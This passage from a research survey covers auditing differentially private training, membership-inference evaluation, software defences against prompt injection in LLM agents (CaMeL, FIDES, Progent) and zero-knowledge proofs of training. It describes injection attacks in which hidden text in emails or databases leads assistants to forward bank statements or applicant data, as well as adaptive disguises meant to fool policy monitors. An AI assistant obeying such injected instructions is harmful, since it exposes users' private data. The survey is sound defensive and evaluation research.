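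A third attacker, who could choose only the target's gradient, never exceeded the claimed ε. This gives owners of such models some reassurance, since real attackers usually control even less. But the claim is still false as stated, because it covered every attacker.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that the gaps are also substantial when training passes through the data several times. Designers can avoid the problem by selecting records as the proof assumes, and the paper describes a way to select records independently at scale by spreading the work over many machines.

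Another mismatch is that most proofs analyse the noisy total from step 4, whereas many programs then divide it by the batch size. Other researchers had already noticed this problem for one version of the division, but had not worked out how it affects the guarantee. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) analyse it systematically in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. They point out that the batch size, or the dataset size used to calculate it, can depend on whether the target is present. Dividing by it changes the amount of noise very slightly, but the same change affects every parameter, so an attacker can detect it in a model with many parameters. They calculate that in some cases an attacker who correctly identifies half the members could have a false-positive rate below 20%, although the usual analysis implies a rate above 40%.

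Wang and colleagues audited the code of four published methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library, and all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. They audited them only on small datasets, because large ones would have required too much computation. Adding one record also changes the size of a small dataset by a larger proportion. A simple remedy seems to be dividing by a fixed number chosen without looking at the data. This reveals nothing new, because an attacker who had the noisy total could do the same division.

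An audit that only compares a program's inputs with its outputs may show that something is wrong without showing where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that such audits are a poor tool for real programs, which chain many components together. It proposes a "privacy debugger" that programmers would use during development to inspect the intermediate steps. Outsiders would also need evidence that the private training took place, because a correct program protects nobody if its owner runs a different one.

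### Is the proved ε too pessimistic?

When the program is correct, audits show the gap between the leakage that attacks find and the limit that the proof sets. There were good reasons to expect a large gap, since the usual proof assumes that the attacker sees the noisy total at every step, while most owners release only the final model. The proof also covers the worst possible dataset.

According to Modi and colleagues, auditors have repeatedly measured an ε within about 30% of the proved one, first with an attacker who could dictate gradients and later with attackers who saw only the final model. The owner of a model with a proved ε of 8 therefore can't assume that the true figure is 1. Auditors do choose conditions that favour the attacker, such as an unusual canary, so an ordinary record may well be safer.

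These audits train thousands of models, which is impractical when the model is large. Another design needs only one training run. It includes each of many canaries with probability one half, and the auditor then guesses which ones were included. In 2024, Annamalai and colleagues rejected this design because its bounds were too low to be useful for DP-SGD. Earlier experiments had also suggested that for some algorithms its bounds never reach the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies these limits.

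*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improved the design by using the fact that the quantity the auditor measures approaches a normal distribution over many training steps. Its audits of DP-SGD reached 63% to 84% of the proved ε at 95% confidence and detected programming errors that earlier one-run audits had missed. The auditor needed white-box access to the training, so the method suits developers more than outsiders.

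A low audit result is harder to interpret than a high one. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that drops records that look unusual during training. They proved that the filter does not weaken the guarantee, and in most of their audits the measured ε fell, sometimes to almost zero, with little loss of accuracy. They suggest that either the filtered algorithm leaks less than the proof allows, or existing audits fail to detect some of the leakage.

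The second explanation is worth taking seriously because canaries are unusual records, and an audit can't measure much about a record that the filter has thrown out. Modi and colleagues tried canaries designed to get past the filter, and checked that other records had not become as exposed as canaries are without the filter. They also say that a measured ε is not a guarantee, and they hope auditors and designers will take turns improving on each other's work. That process went badly for designers of ad hoc defences, but here designers still have the original proof if an auditor defeats their improvements.

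### Privacy defences without a proof

Since provable privacy makes models less accurate, many designers have proposed defences that merely seem to stop membership inference. For a long time, these designers measured success by the attack's average accuracy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is a bad measure. Suppose an attack identifies membership with certainty for 1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.5%, which looks harmless, but it has exposed one person in a hundred.

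Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They also introduced a stronger attack that accounts for some records being easier to learn than others. The attacker trains substitute models, some with the target record and some without it, measures how well each group fits the record, and checks which group the real model resembles more. At low false-positive rates, this attack was ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

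Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) that even the better measure is an average, because it counts the share of all members the attacker can identify. They invented a defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anybody else. That person has no privacy, but in a test with 50,000 records the attacker's true-positive rate is at most 0.002 percentage points above the false-positive rate, so the defence looks excellent. Adding more people to the test makes it look even better.

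Real models have similar victims. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, to measure each picture's risk separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of members overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed picture. The most exposed pictures tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land or people labelled "truck". In a medical dataset, the most exposed record might belong to a patient with a rare disease, who would also be harmed most by the exposure.

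Differential privacy has no such gap between the average and the worst case, because its inequality holds for every record. To test defences by the same standard without training 20,000 models each time, Aerni and colleagues used 64 models and 500 canaries, each in the training data of half the models. When the canaries were the 500 most exposed real pictures, the attack identified 63% of members, because the risk falls off quickly after the first few. Using randomly mislabelled pictures instead brought the rate close to the worst case of 99.9%.

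They then tested five defences:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, and replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the model from fitting its training data too closely.
- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final one to imitate, for each record, only the models that never saw it.
- A fourth defence trains the final model purely on artificial pictures.
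- A fifth learns most of what it knows from pictures without their labels.

Each of the five defences needed its own attack. Mislabelled canaries, for instance, are useless against a method that ignores labels. When the attacks and canaries suited the defence, the measured leakage was about ten times what the usual evaluations had suggested, and the ranking of the defences changed completely. None of the defences protected the most exposed records effectively. The evaluators don't claim to have found the best attacks, so the true leakage may be higher.

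Aerni and colleagues also compared the five defences with DP-SGD. Earlier papers had made DP-SGD look bad by using old versions with strong guarantees and low accuracy. Aerni and colleagues used up-to-date techniques and reduced the noise until the model was about as accurate as those trained with the other defences, at 88% or more. DP-SGD then leaked less than all five, but its privacy proof had become worthless, because very high accuracy on these pictures can require an ε above 100 million.

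Used like this, DP-SGD is an ad hoc defence too. Its good result comes from tests on one dataset, and a better attack could overturn the ranking. Clipping and noise still limit how much the model can depend on any single record, which may be why it did well. An owner who won't accept the accuracy loss that a real guarantee requires probably has no better option at present.

### What counts as one record

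Two models with the same ε may offer different protection, because the guarantee depends on what counts as a record and how the compared datasets differ. Some proofs compare a dataset with and without one record, while others replace one record with another. Annamalai and colleagues note that replacement typically requires about twice as much noise for the same ε, because it amounts to removing one record and adding another.

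The difference is larger when one person supplies many records. Suppose a company trains the e-mail assistant on its customers' mail, counts each message as a record, and proves an ε of 1. If a customer has mentioned an illness in ten messages, applying the definition once for each message gives an ε of 10 for all ten together (leaving δ aside). Removing them could then change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The company's claim is true, but it gives this customer almost no assurance that the illness will stay secret. To protect customers, the company would have to count all of a person's mail as one record and clip its combined influence, which requires more noise or very many customers.

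Copies also weaken a privacy guarantee, and they are harder to find. If ten websites repeat someone's address, a guarantee for each web page is ten times weaker for the address. A guarantee that covers everything a person wrote doesn't fully solve this, because other people may write about that person's illness too. Unlike a row in a hospital's table, an e-mail has no natural boundary around one person's information.

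Such choices are pressing for language models trained at large scale with differential privacy. Wang and colleagues mention VaultGemma, which Google calls the most capable differentially private language model in the world. Anyone who relies on such a model needs to know both its ε and whether a record is a person, a document or a passage of fixed length.

The guarantee also covers only the data that went through the private algorithm. Designers often train a model on public data without differential privacy, then use DP-SGD to adapt it to private data. This gives a much better combination of accuracy and ε, because the model has less to learn from the private data. But the public data gets no protection. If a public web page contains something that the person it describes never meant to publish, the model may memorise it even though the privacy proof is correct.

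No theorem determines which ε to choose. According to Aerni and colleagues, some organisations have released systems with an ε of 50. At that value, e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee places practically no limit on membership inference. A more sensible method is to start from how much attack success the owner can tolerate. If an attacker may identify at most 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, ε must be no more than ln 10, or about 2.3. Somebody still has to decide what is tolerable, and the people in the dataset may disagree with the owner.

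### Membership tests on language models

Developers of most language models give no differential privacy guarantee, so people try to find out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a certain book or article. A fair test compares members (texts in the training data) with non-members that are otherwise alike. Researchers using CIFAR-10 can easily get comparable groups of images by dividing the collection at random before training. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial language model, because its developer has already chosen the training data and seldom publishes it.

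Some researchers therefore collected non-members afterwards, for example by taking texts from after the model's release. But newer texts mention newer events, so a program can score well without looking at the model if it answers "not a member" whenever a text refers to something recent. Rando and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Duan and colleagues and by Das and colleagues, to support the point that such comparisons mislead. The second found that "blind baselines", which ignore the model, beat membership inference attacks. The same problem can arise when members and non-members come from different sources, since a test may only be detecting the style of a website.

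An attack that does well on a badly matched test may thus have detected nothing about training. This doesn't show that language models leak little, because many of the attacks are also weak. They apply one threshold to every text, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that they therefore can't reliably tell non-members that are easy to predict from members that are hard to predict. A model may predict a standard legal disclaimer well even though that copy was never in its training data, and predict a strange poem badly even though the poem was. Adjusting the threshold for each text using substitute models, as in the attack on image classifiers, would fix this, but training enough of them is seldom practical for large language models.

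Rando and colleagues (2026) doubt that the question is well defined. A model trained on reviews and encyclopaedia articles may reproduce the plot of a Harry Potter novel even if the book was not in its training data. Measuring what the book itself contributed would require retraining the model without it, which they consider computationally impractical. They conclude that nobody can properly evaluate these attacks on such models.

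That claim seems right for outsiders but too strong for developers, who can write several hundred canaries and toss a coin to decide whether each goes into the training data. Members and non-members then differ only by chance, and one training run is enough. This measures how much the model leaks about texts like the canaries. It can't show whether the model was trained on a particular novel, which is usually what an author who suspects a developer wants to know.

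## Guarantees enforced by the software around a model

Certificates cover small changes to an input, and differential privacy covers training data, but neither limits what an e-mail assistant does after it reads a hostile message. Most attempts to make the model itself ignore such messages have failed against adaptive attackers. Some designers therefore assume that an attacker can make the model output anything, and they use ordinary software to limit what that output can cause. The filter that leaked nothing in Deep and colleagues' test was a simple example of such software.

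*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 report for the US Air Force, which described a "reference monitor" that must check every action against a policy. Attackers must be unable to alter the monitor, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Nobody can verify a language model this way, but a short program that compares an address with a list is easy to check.

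### Information-flow control

An assistant that is allowed to send e-mail for its user might also send e-mail for an attacker, so a list of permitted tools is not enough. Information-flow control also labels each piece of data with permissions. Anything computed from the data inherits its label, and the software checks the labels before it acts.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one label for confidentiality and another for integrity. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one message, and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, then only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both. The integrity label records who could have written the data, or just whether it is trusted. When it lists writers, the summary's label includes everyone on either message's list, because any of them could have influenced the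 summary.

Any part of a language model's input may affect any part of its output, so Costa and colleagues give the output the combined labels of everything in the input. Once the input includes an e-mail from a stranger, everything the assistant writes counts as untrusted. A rule that only trusted output may trigger an action would then block most of what the assistant could do. Designers have to allow useful actions without letting the stranger take control of the assistant.

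### How CaMeL handles an e-mail request

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise this week's messages about the budget and send the summary to Dana, the user's manager. One of those messages is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address.

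1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no e-mail. It writes a short program that finds the messages, gets a summary of them and sends it to Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them under a name, so the program can pass them on without the planning model seeing them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary. The attacker's order may fool this model, but all it can do is return text.
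4. The interpreter labels the summary according to where the messages came from and who may read them.
5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that Dana may read everything that went into it. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

The bank statements are safe because no step in the program fetches them. The summary isn't, because the attacker's message helped to produce it.

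### The exact property and its assumptions

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee in two parts. Let *u* be the user's request together with other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions, and let *P*(*u*) be the program the planning model writes. Then for all untrusted data *d*:

- the assistant makes only the tool calls that *P*(*u*) specifies for *d*, and
- every one of those calls satisfies the policy *S*.

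They call the first part control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new branch. In the earlier notation for guarantees, class *A* contains everyone who can write something the assistant reads, with no limit on wording, attempts or computing time, and the failure probability *p* is zero. The certificates for language models cover much smaller classes.

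The guarantee holds even if neither model can resist attack, as long as the user's request and the tool descriptions contain no hostile text, the interpreter works correctly and is out of the attacker's reach, and the labels are right. Its usefulness also depends on the policy and the program. If the planning model misinterprets the user's request and writes the wrong program, CaMeL will still run it.

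A program can also be so broad that the first part gives no protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL, with its policies switched off, on a task that told the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the assistant's actions without departing from the program.

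### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these systems use the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which two of CaMeL's designers had earlier helped build. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each task is paired with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives 629 test cases. Program code, not a language model, checks the simulated accounts to decide whether the user and the attacker achieved their goals.

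According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also processed and produced nearly three times as much text as the undefended assistant. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, adapted the published code and reran all the tests.

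| System | Tester | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with the defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Its designers | 84% | 77% | None within the threat model |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | Not compared | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 84.3% | 50.0% | None that broke the policies |

(The figures for FIDES, a Microsoft design discussed below, are averages over the four settings.)

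*The LLMbda Calculus* explains the qualification in the first row. Two attacks succeeded in the designers' own tests. In one, the user told the assistant to follow a document that contained a payment instruction, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the assistant quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a success for the attacker.

The gap between 77% and 29.9% is harder to explain, since the two tests differed in more than one way and a competitor has little reason to tune CaMeL. *MetaPermit* (2026), which also proposes a rival, examined individual runs with one model, MiniMax-M2.7. In 5,581 cases, CaMeL stopped the attack but did not finish the user's task. In 84% of these, the assistant made at most two tool calls and then ended with a message, often just the e-mails or bills it had retrieved. An assistant that stops this early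 gives an attack few chances to succeed, so the absence of successful attacks in such runs is weak evidence about the defence, and the case for CaMeL's security has to rest on its design.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under these defenses. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their extended version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable. In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with the reasoning model o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

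### Tasks whose plan depends on what the assistant reads

A better model can't help if nobody could write the plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan, so a defence can do well on AgentDojo by sticking to the first plan. They wrote 60 tasks that each require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the customer to log in. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of these tasks, with or without an attack, with any model Li and colleagues tried. No attack succeeded either.

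FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, plans as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a name and gives the planning model only the name, so the model's output remains trusted. If the planning model needs information from the data, it can query a second model that has no tools and restrict the form of the answer.

For example, a user might ask the assistant to check three e-mails and, if one asks for a meeting, add it to the calendar. The second model reads the e-mails and may answer only "yes" or "no". A hostile e-mail can make the answer wrong, but a one-word answer cannot contain an instruction to forward a password. The policy can therefore let the planning model act on it. The second model then extracts the date and the names, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. An attacker can still put a false meeting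 in the calendar.

Costa and colleagues tested a version without the restricted answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. They used GPT-4o and one strong fixed attack. With policies on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues read the records and decided that none was a real violation. The cases they excluded across their tests included attacks that the policy had blocked and actions that it allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link. Their count of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack broke the policy.

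An ordinary assistant with the same labels and policies also had no real violations, but FIDES was more useful, completing 50.0% of the tasks compared with 41.9%. Hiding data reduces usefulness even with the policies off. The paper's introduction gives this loss as 6.3%, but its results show a drop of 23.7 percentage points.

### Simpler designs for narrower assistants

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. It describes six designs that achieve this to some degree by making the assistant less general, the most elaborate of which is CaMeL.

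In the simplest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text returned by an action can't influence it, but it can't summarise anything either. A customer-service assistant built this way might send a link to the last order or point the customer to the password settings. Another design gives each document to a separate model that may return only a yes or a no. If the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, the worst a hostile file can do is cause the model to class it as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

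Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an e-mail and calendar assistant could handle most requests with a plan made in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. Li and colleagues' results suggest less optimism, though the two groups have different tasks in mind. People do ask an assistant to deal with whatever a message requests. Nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

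### Adaptive tests of these systems

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, and earlier defences also looked strong against fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues therefore used an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes and updates the rules. They presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, hoping that the model would permit it.

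The test covered eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings on a small open model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. *guardscope* (2026) calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, although Progent's designers had already reported similar results from their own adaptive attacks.

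An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the assistant itself less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. They work for a company that builds security tools on this principle, and they describe their result as one small data point. Attackers who know the rules could also try to reach their goal using only permitted actions, which this experiment did not test.

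### What the guarantees leave out

CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that only change text. In the budget example, the attacker can make the summary say that the board has approved a payment. Dana receives a message that the user asked for, from the right sender. She authorises the payment herself, so the assistant performs no forbidden action.

The problem is worse when false content determines what the assistant does next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A fake cookie notice fooled the assistant even when one model checked a screenshot and another checked the page's code. Broader checks caught more fakes but made the assistant much less useful.

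Secrets can also leak through the pattern of actions. Suppose an assistant's plan is to send a supplier a reminder only if the bank has not reported an overdraft. The reminder contains nothing secret, but a supplier who knows the plan and receives no reminder learns about the overdraft. Costa and colleagues' formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only the effects of a fixed sequence of actions. If two sets of data *d*₁ and *d*₂ differ only in their secrets, and *g* is the effect of that sequence, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) look the same to an outsider. The outsider may still learn something from which sequence the assistant chose. Preventing that would mean forbidding nearly every visible action after the assistant had read a secret, so Costa and colleagues settled for the weaker property.

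CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which uses errors that an attacker triggers on purpose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to writing CaMeL's plans in a restricted form of Python, whose error handling makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go. A strict policy can also create a leak because, as *guardscope* notes, attackers can extract information from which actions a monitor refuses.

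Someone also has to write the policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL without any, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. With policies, none succeeded, but the assistant became far less useful. Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on the AgentDyn tasks because it would have needed extensive policies for each setting. To save effort, an owner might allow all messages within the company, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could then have the assistant ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert.

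Labels can also be wrong. These systems normally trust whatever the user types, so if an attacker tricks the user into pasting text from a web page, the planning model will treat it as part of the request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, found the same mistake between assistants. They asked three assistants, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating assistant treated the database text as untrusted, but included the summary in its request to the assistant that sends messages. That assistant treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Control-flow integrity held within each assistant but not across the three together.

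The remedy was to pass instructions and data separately, with labels attached. On a benchmark of such teams, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the remedy. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it does not measure the risk from an attacker who knows the weak point, like the one in the job-applicant example.

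When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a vigilant user would stop many attacks, but tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A draft that is easy to check on a desktop screen is difficult to check through a voice interface. Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters. Each request also makes users more likely to approve the next one without checking it, so a policy that requires approval too often may protect less than one that rarely requires it.

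### Can anyone prevent prompt injection completely?

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the Centre's view. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by setting the structure of the command before they insert what the visitor typed. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and warns buyers about products that claim to stop it.

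OpenAI's position is similar. Narisetty and colleagues quote it as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They present Anthropic as also conceding this, but their evidence is attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5. Those rates show that the model was vulnerable, but they don't show what the company expects in future. Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, write that the main existing defences give no strong assurance and that critical uses, such as banking and medicine, need deterministic guarantees. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom work at Google and IBM, doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models can offer any reliable guarantees.

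None of this contradicts CaMeL's guarantee, which limits only the actions that follow when an injected instruction fools the model that reads it. David C also recommends using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. He passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's e-mail could not open the user's other messages or send anything in the user's name. He suggests that a task may not be a good use for a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

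## What would count as a verifiable guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee about tool calls helps customers only if the company selling the assistant really runs CaMeL. Customers see e-mails going out but can't inspect the interpreter. The company might still call its assistant "verified", because people use that word for three different things:

- Someone has proved that a mathematical model of the system has a certain property.
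- Someone has tested the system that the developer actually built.
- Outsiders can check evidence about the system without trusting the developer.

A hospital that trains a model on patients' records could rely on a correct theorem about DP-SGD but run a program that adds too little noise. An audit may catch that mistake, but patients who read that the program passed an audit still have to trust that the hospital used that program and not a more accurate one without privacy protection.

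*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box audits, which only observe a program from outside, cannot verify any guarantee of differential privacy, however many tests they run. Its counterexample is a training program that behaves normally until somebody activates a hidden trigger, and then outputs the training data. An auditor who never activates the trigger will find nothing wrong.

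Researchers have known for decades that a proof may not apply to the running system. Herley and van Oorschot cite a 1987 essay by Donald Good, who favoured formal verification but warned that a property proved about a model may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate. Two years later Schaefer warned that developers who trust formal methods too much and neglect rigorous testing may gain only a false sense of security.

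### Five conditions

If outsiders are supposed to check a claim of security, it should meet at least these five conditions, each of which has a source in the literature:

1. The claim names a property. Good wanted precisely stated requirements that people could use to judge whether a system succeeds.
2. It names a class of adversaries. Pavlovic and Seidel point out that every security claim is relative to a given system and a given model of the attacks.
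3. It states its assumptions. Schaefer wrote that people need to understand both the scope of a formal result and the assumptions behind it.
4. It comes with evidence for each assumption. Herley and van Oorschot quote Claude Shannon, who wrote of his own information theory that if people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, that is an experimental fact and not a mathematical one.
5. It states what observation would refute it, as Herley and van Oorschot recommend, following Platt.

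The table applies these conditions to four kinds of defence from earlier sections.

| Defence | Property | Adversaries | Main assumption | Evidence for the assumption | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection filter with tests only | The assistant ignores hidden instructions | Often only those who use the tested attacks | Future attacks will resemble the tested ones | Poor, since adaptive attacks usually succeed | A successful attack, if the designer fixed the class in advance |
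| Robustness certificate | The label of one picture stays the same | Anyone who keeps within the size limit | The deployed network computes what the verifier analysed | Mixed, since rounding can break it | A permitted change that alters the label |
| Differentially private training | One record has a limited effect on the output | Everyone | The program follows the analysed algorithm | Mixed, since audits have found programs that don't | A measured ε above the proved one |
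| CaMeL | The assistant makes only planned and permitted tool calls | Anyone who can write untrusted text that it reads | The labels are right and the interpreter works | Mixed, since labels failed between assistants | A call outside the plan or the policy |

The last three claims are precise enough for an outsider to refute, a large advantage over the filter. But the weakest part of all four is the evidence for their assumptions, and the developer usually holds most of it, including the code, the data and the machines. Cryptographers have found ways for outsiders to check some of it.

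### Proving how a model was trained

The hospital could give an auditor its data, code and random numbers so the auditor could repeat the training, but this would reveal every patient's record. A zero-knowledge proof lets the hospital convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) formally defines a proof of training. A public algorithm *T* takes a dataset *D* and random numbers *J*, and returns a model *M* = *T*(*D*, *J*). The hospital first commits to *D*, *J* and *M* by publishing a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal them but prevents the hospital from changing them later. It must then convince the auditor that the committed model came from the committed data. A valid scheme must be complete (an honest hospital can convince the auditor), sound (a dishonest one can't, except with negligible probability) and zero-knowledge.

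An auditor can check a long calculation without repeating it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain one of the main techniques, called sumcheck. Most of a neural network's work is adding up products. If the hospital claims that about a billion products have a certain total, sumcheck tests the claim in about 30 rounds, because each round halves the size of the problem. In each round the hospital supplies a simple polynomial and the auditor picks a random number. A hospital that lies about the total has to supply a wrong polynomial in at least one round. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* points, so if the auditor picks from *p* numbers, the chance of missing the lie in that round is at most *d*/*p*. With *d* = 2 and *p* = 2³¹, that is about one in a billion, and designers can make *p* much larger. After the last round, the auditor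 only has to compare the final answer with the committed data at one random point.

Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to DP-SGD. With the hospital as trainer, their protocol goes like this:

1. The hospital announces the ε and δ it wants to achieve, and agrees on the settings with the auditor, such as the amount of noise, the clipping limit and the number of rounds.
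2. The hospital commits to its training data.
3. The hospital commits to a secret random number *k*. The auditor replies with a random number *r*, and the hospital combines the two, bit by bit, into a seed *s* = *k* ⊕ *r*. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.
4. The hospital trains the model, using *s* to generate all the randomness. It proves in zero knowledge that it carried out every step correctly, including the clipping and the noise.
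5. The auditor checks the proof and calculates ε from the agreed settings with public accounting software.

The third step prevents two kinds of cheating. If the hospital could choose the seed, it could try many and keep one that produced little noise. If the auditor knew the seed, it could work out the noise, which would then no longer protect the patients. Neither party can control *s*, because each contributes a number before it can take the other's into account.

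In tests on CIFAR-10, the protocol produced a classifier with 91% accuracy and a certified ε of 0.55 in about 100 hours. After four hours, accuracy was 80% and ε was 0.18. The protocol relied heavily on a network trained on public pictures, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 60% accuracy for an ε of about 1. That network converted each private picture into a list of features, and the private training fitted only a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, to those features. Shamsabadi and colleagues thought that proofs for training complex models would take too much computation to be practical in most cases.

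The certificate also has a gap that cryptography can't fix. The protocol shuffles the data, but the accounting software does its calculation as if records were selected independently, a mismatch that Chua and colleagues later analysed. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this and say their protocol could select records independently with negligible overhead. Until somebody makes that change, the auditor has excellent evidence that the hospital ran the agreed program, but the 0.55 may be too low.

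### Honest training on dishonest data

A proof of training starts from the committed data, so it doesn't show where the data came from. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined how a dishonest developer could exploit this gap in nine published schemes for certifying a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy without revealing the model. Three schemes were vulnerable, and another three would be if the auditor used public test data, as the schemes' designers had suggested.

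In one experiment, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy on the auditor's data, but was right less than 30% of the time on new data from the same source. The developer had seen the auditor's data in advance and used it to prepare the training data. Because the training itself was done correctly, a proof of correct training would not have exposed the trick.

Confidential-DPproof is one of the three vulnerable schemes. Its guarantee protects a person only if the records correspond to people as the proof assumes. A dishonest trainer can violate that assumption before committing to the data, then follow the protocol exactly and receive a valid certificate, even though the actual protection is much weaker than certified. Nicolas Papernot helped design Confidential-DPproof and co-authored this criticism. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that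 the trainer could prove that each record belongs to a different person, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

For accuracy, they have a complete solution, which is to change the order of the moves. The developer commits to the model first, and only then does the auditor draw *n* fresh test cases at random. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t*, and passes any model whose error on the test cases is at most *t* + *d*. The chance that a model with a true error above *t* + 2*d* will pass is then at most

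2e^(−2*nd*²).

With 10,000 test cases and *d* = 0.02, this is about 0.07%. If *t* is 5%, the auditor can be almost certain that a model that passes has a true error of at most 9%. That error is still an average over ordinary inputs, so the test doesn't rule out a backdoor that only one attacker knows how to trigger.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A customer who pays for a large model may receive answers from a smaller one and never notice. A proof of inference can rule this out. In the version that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes, the provider commits to the model's parameters *W* and then proves that

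*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the answer, *x* is the customer's prompt, *r* is a random seed the provider did not choose, and *F* is the exact calculation that the model performs.

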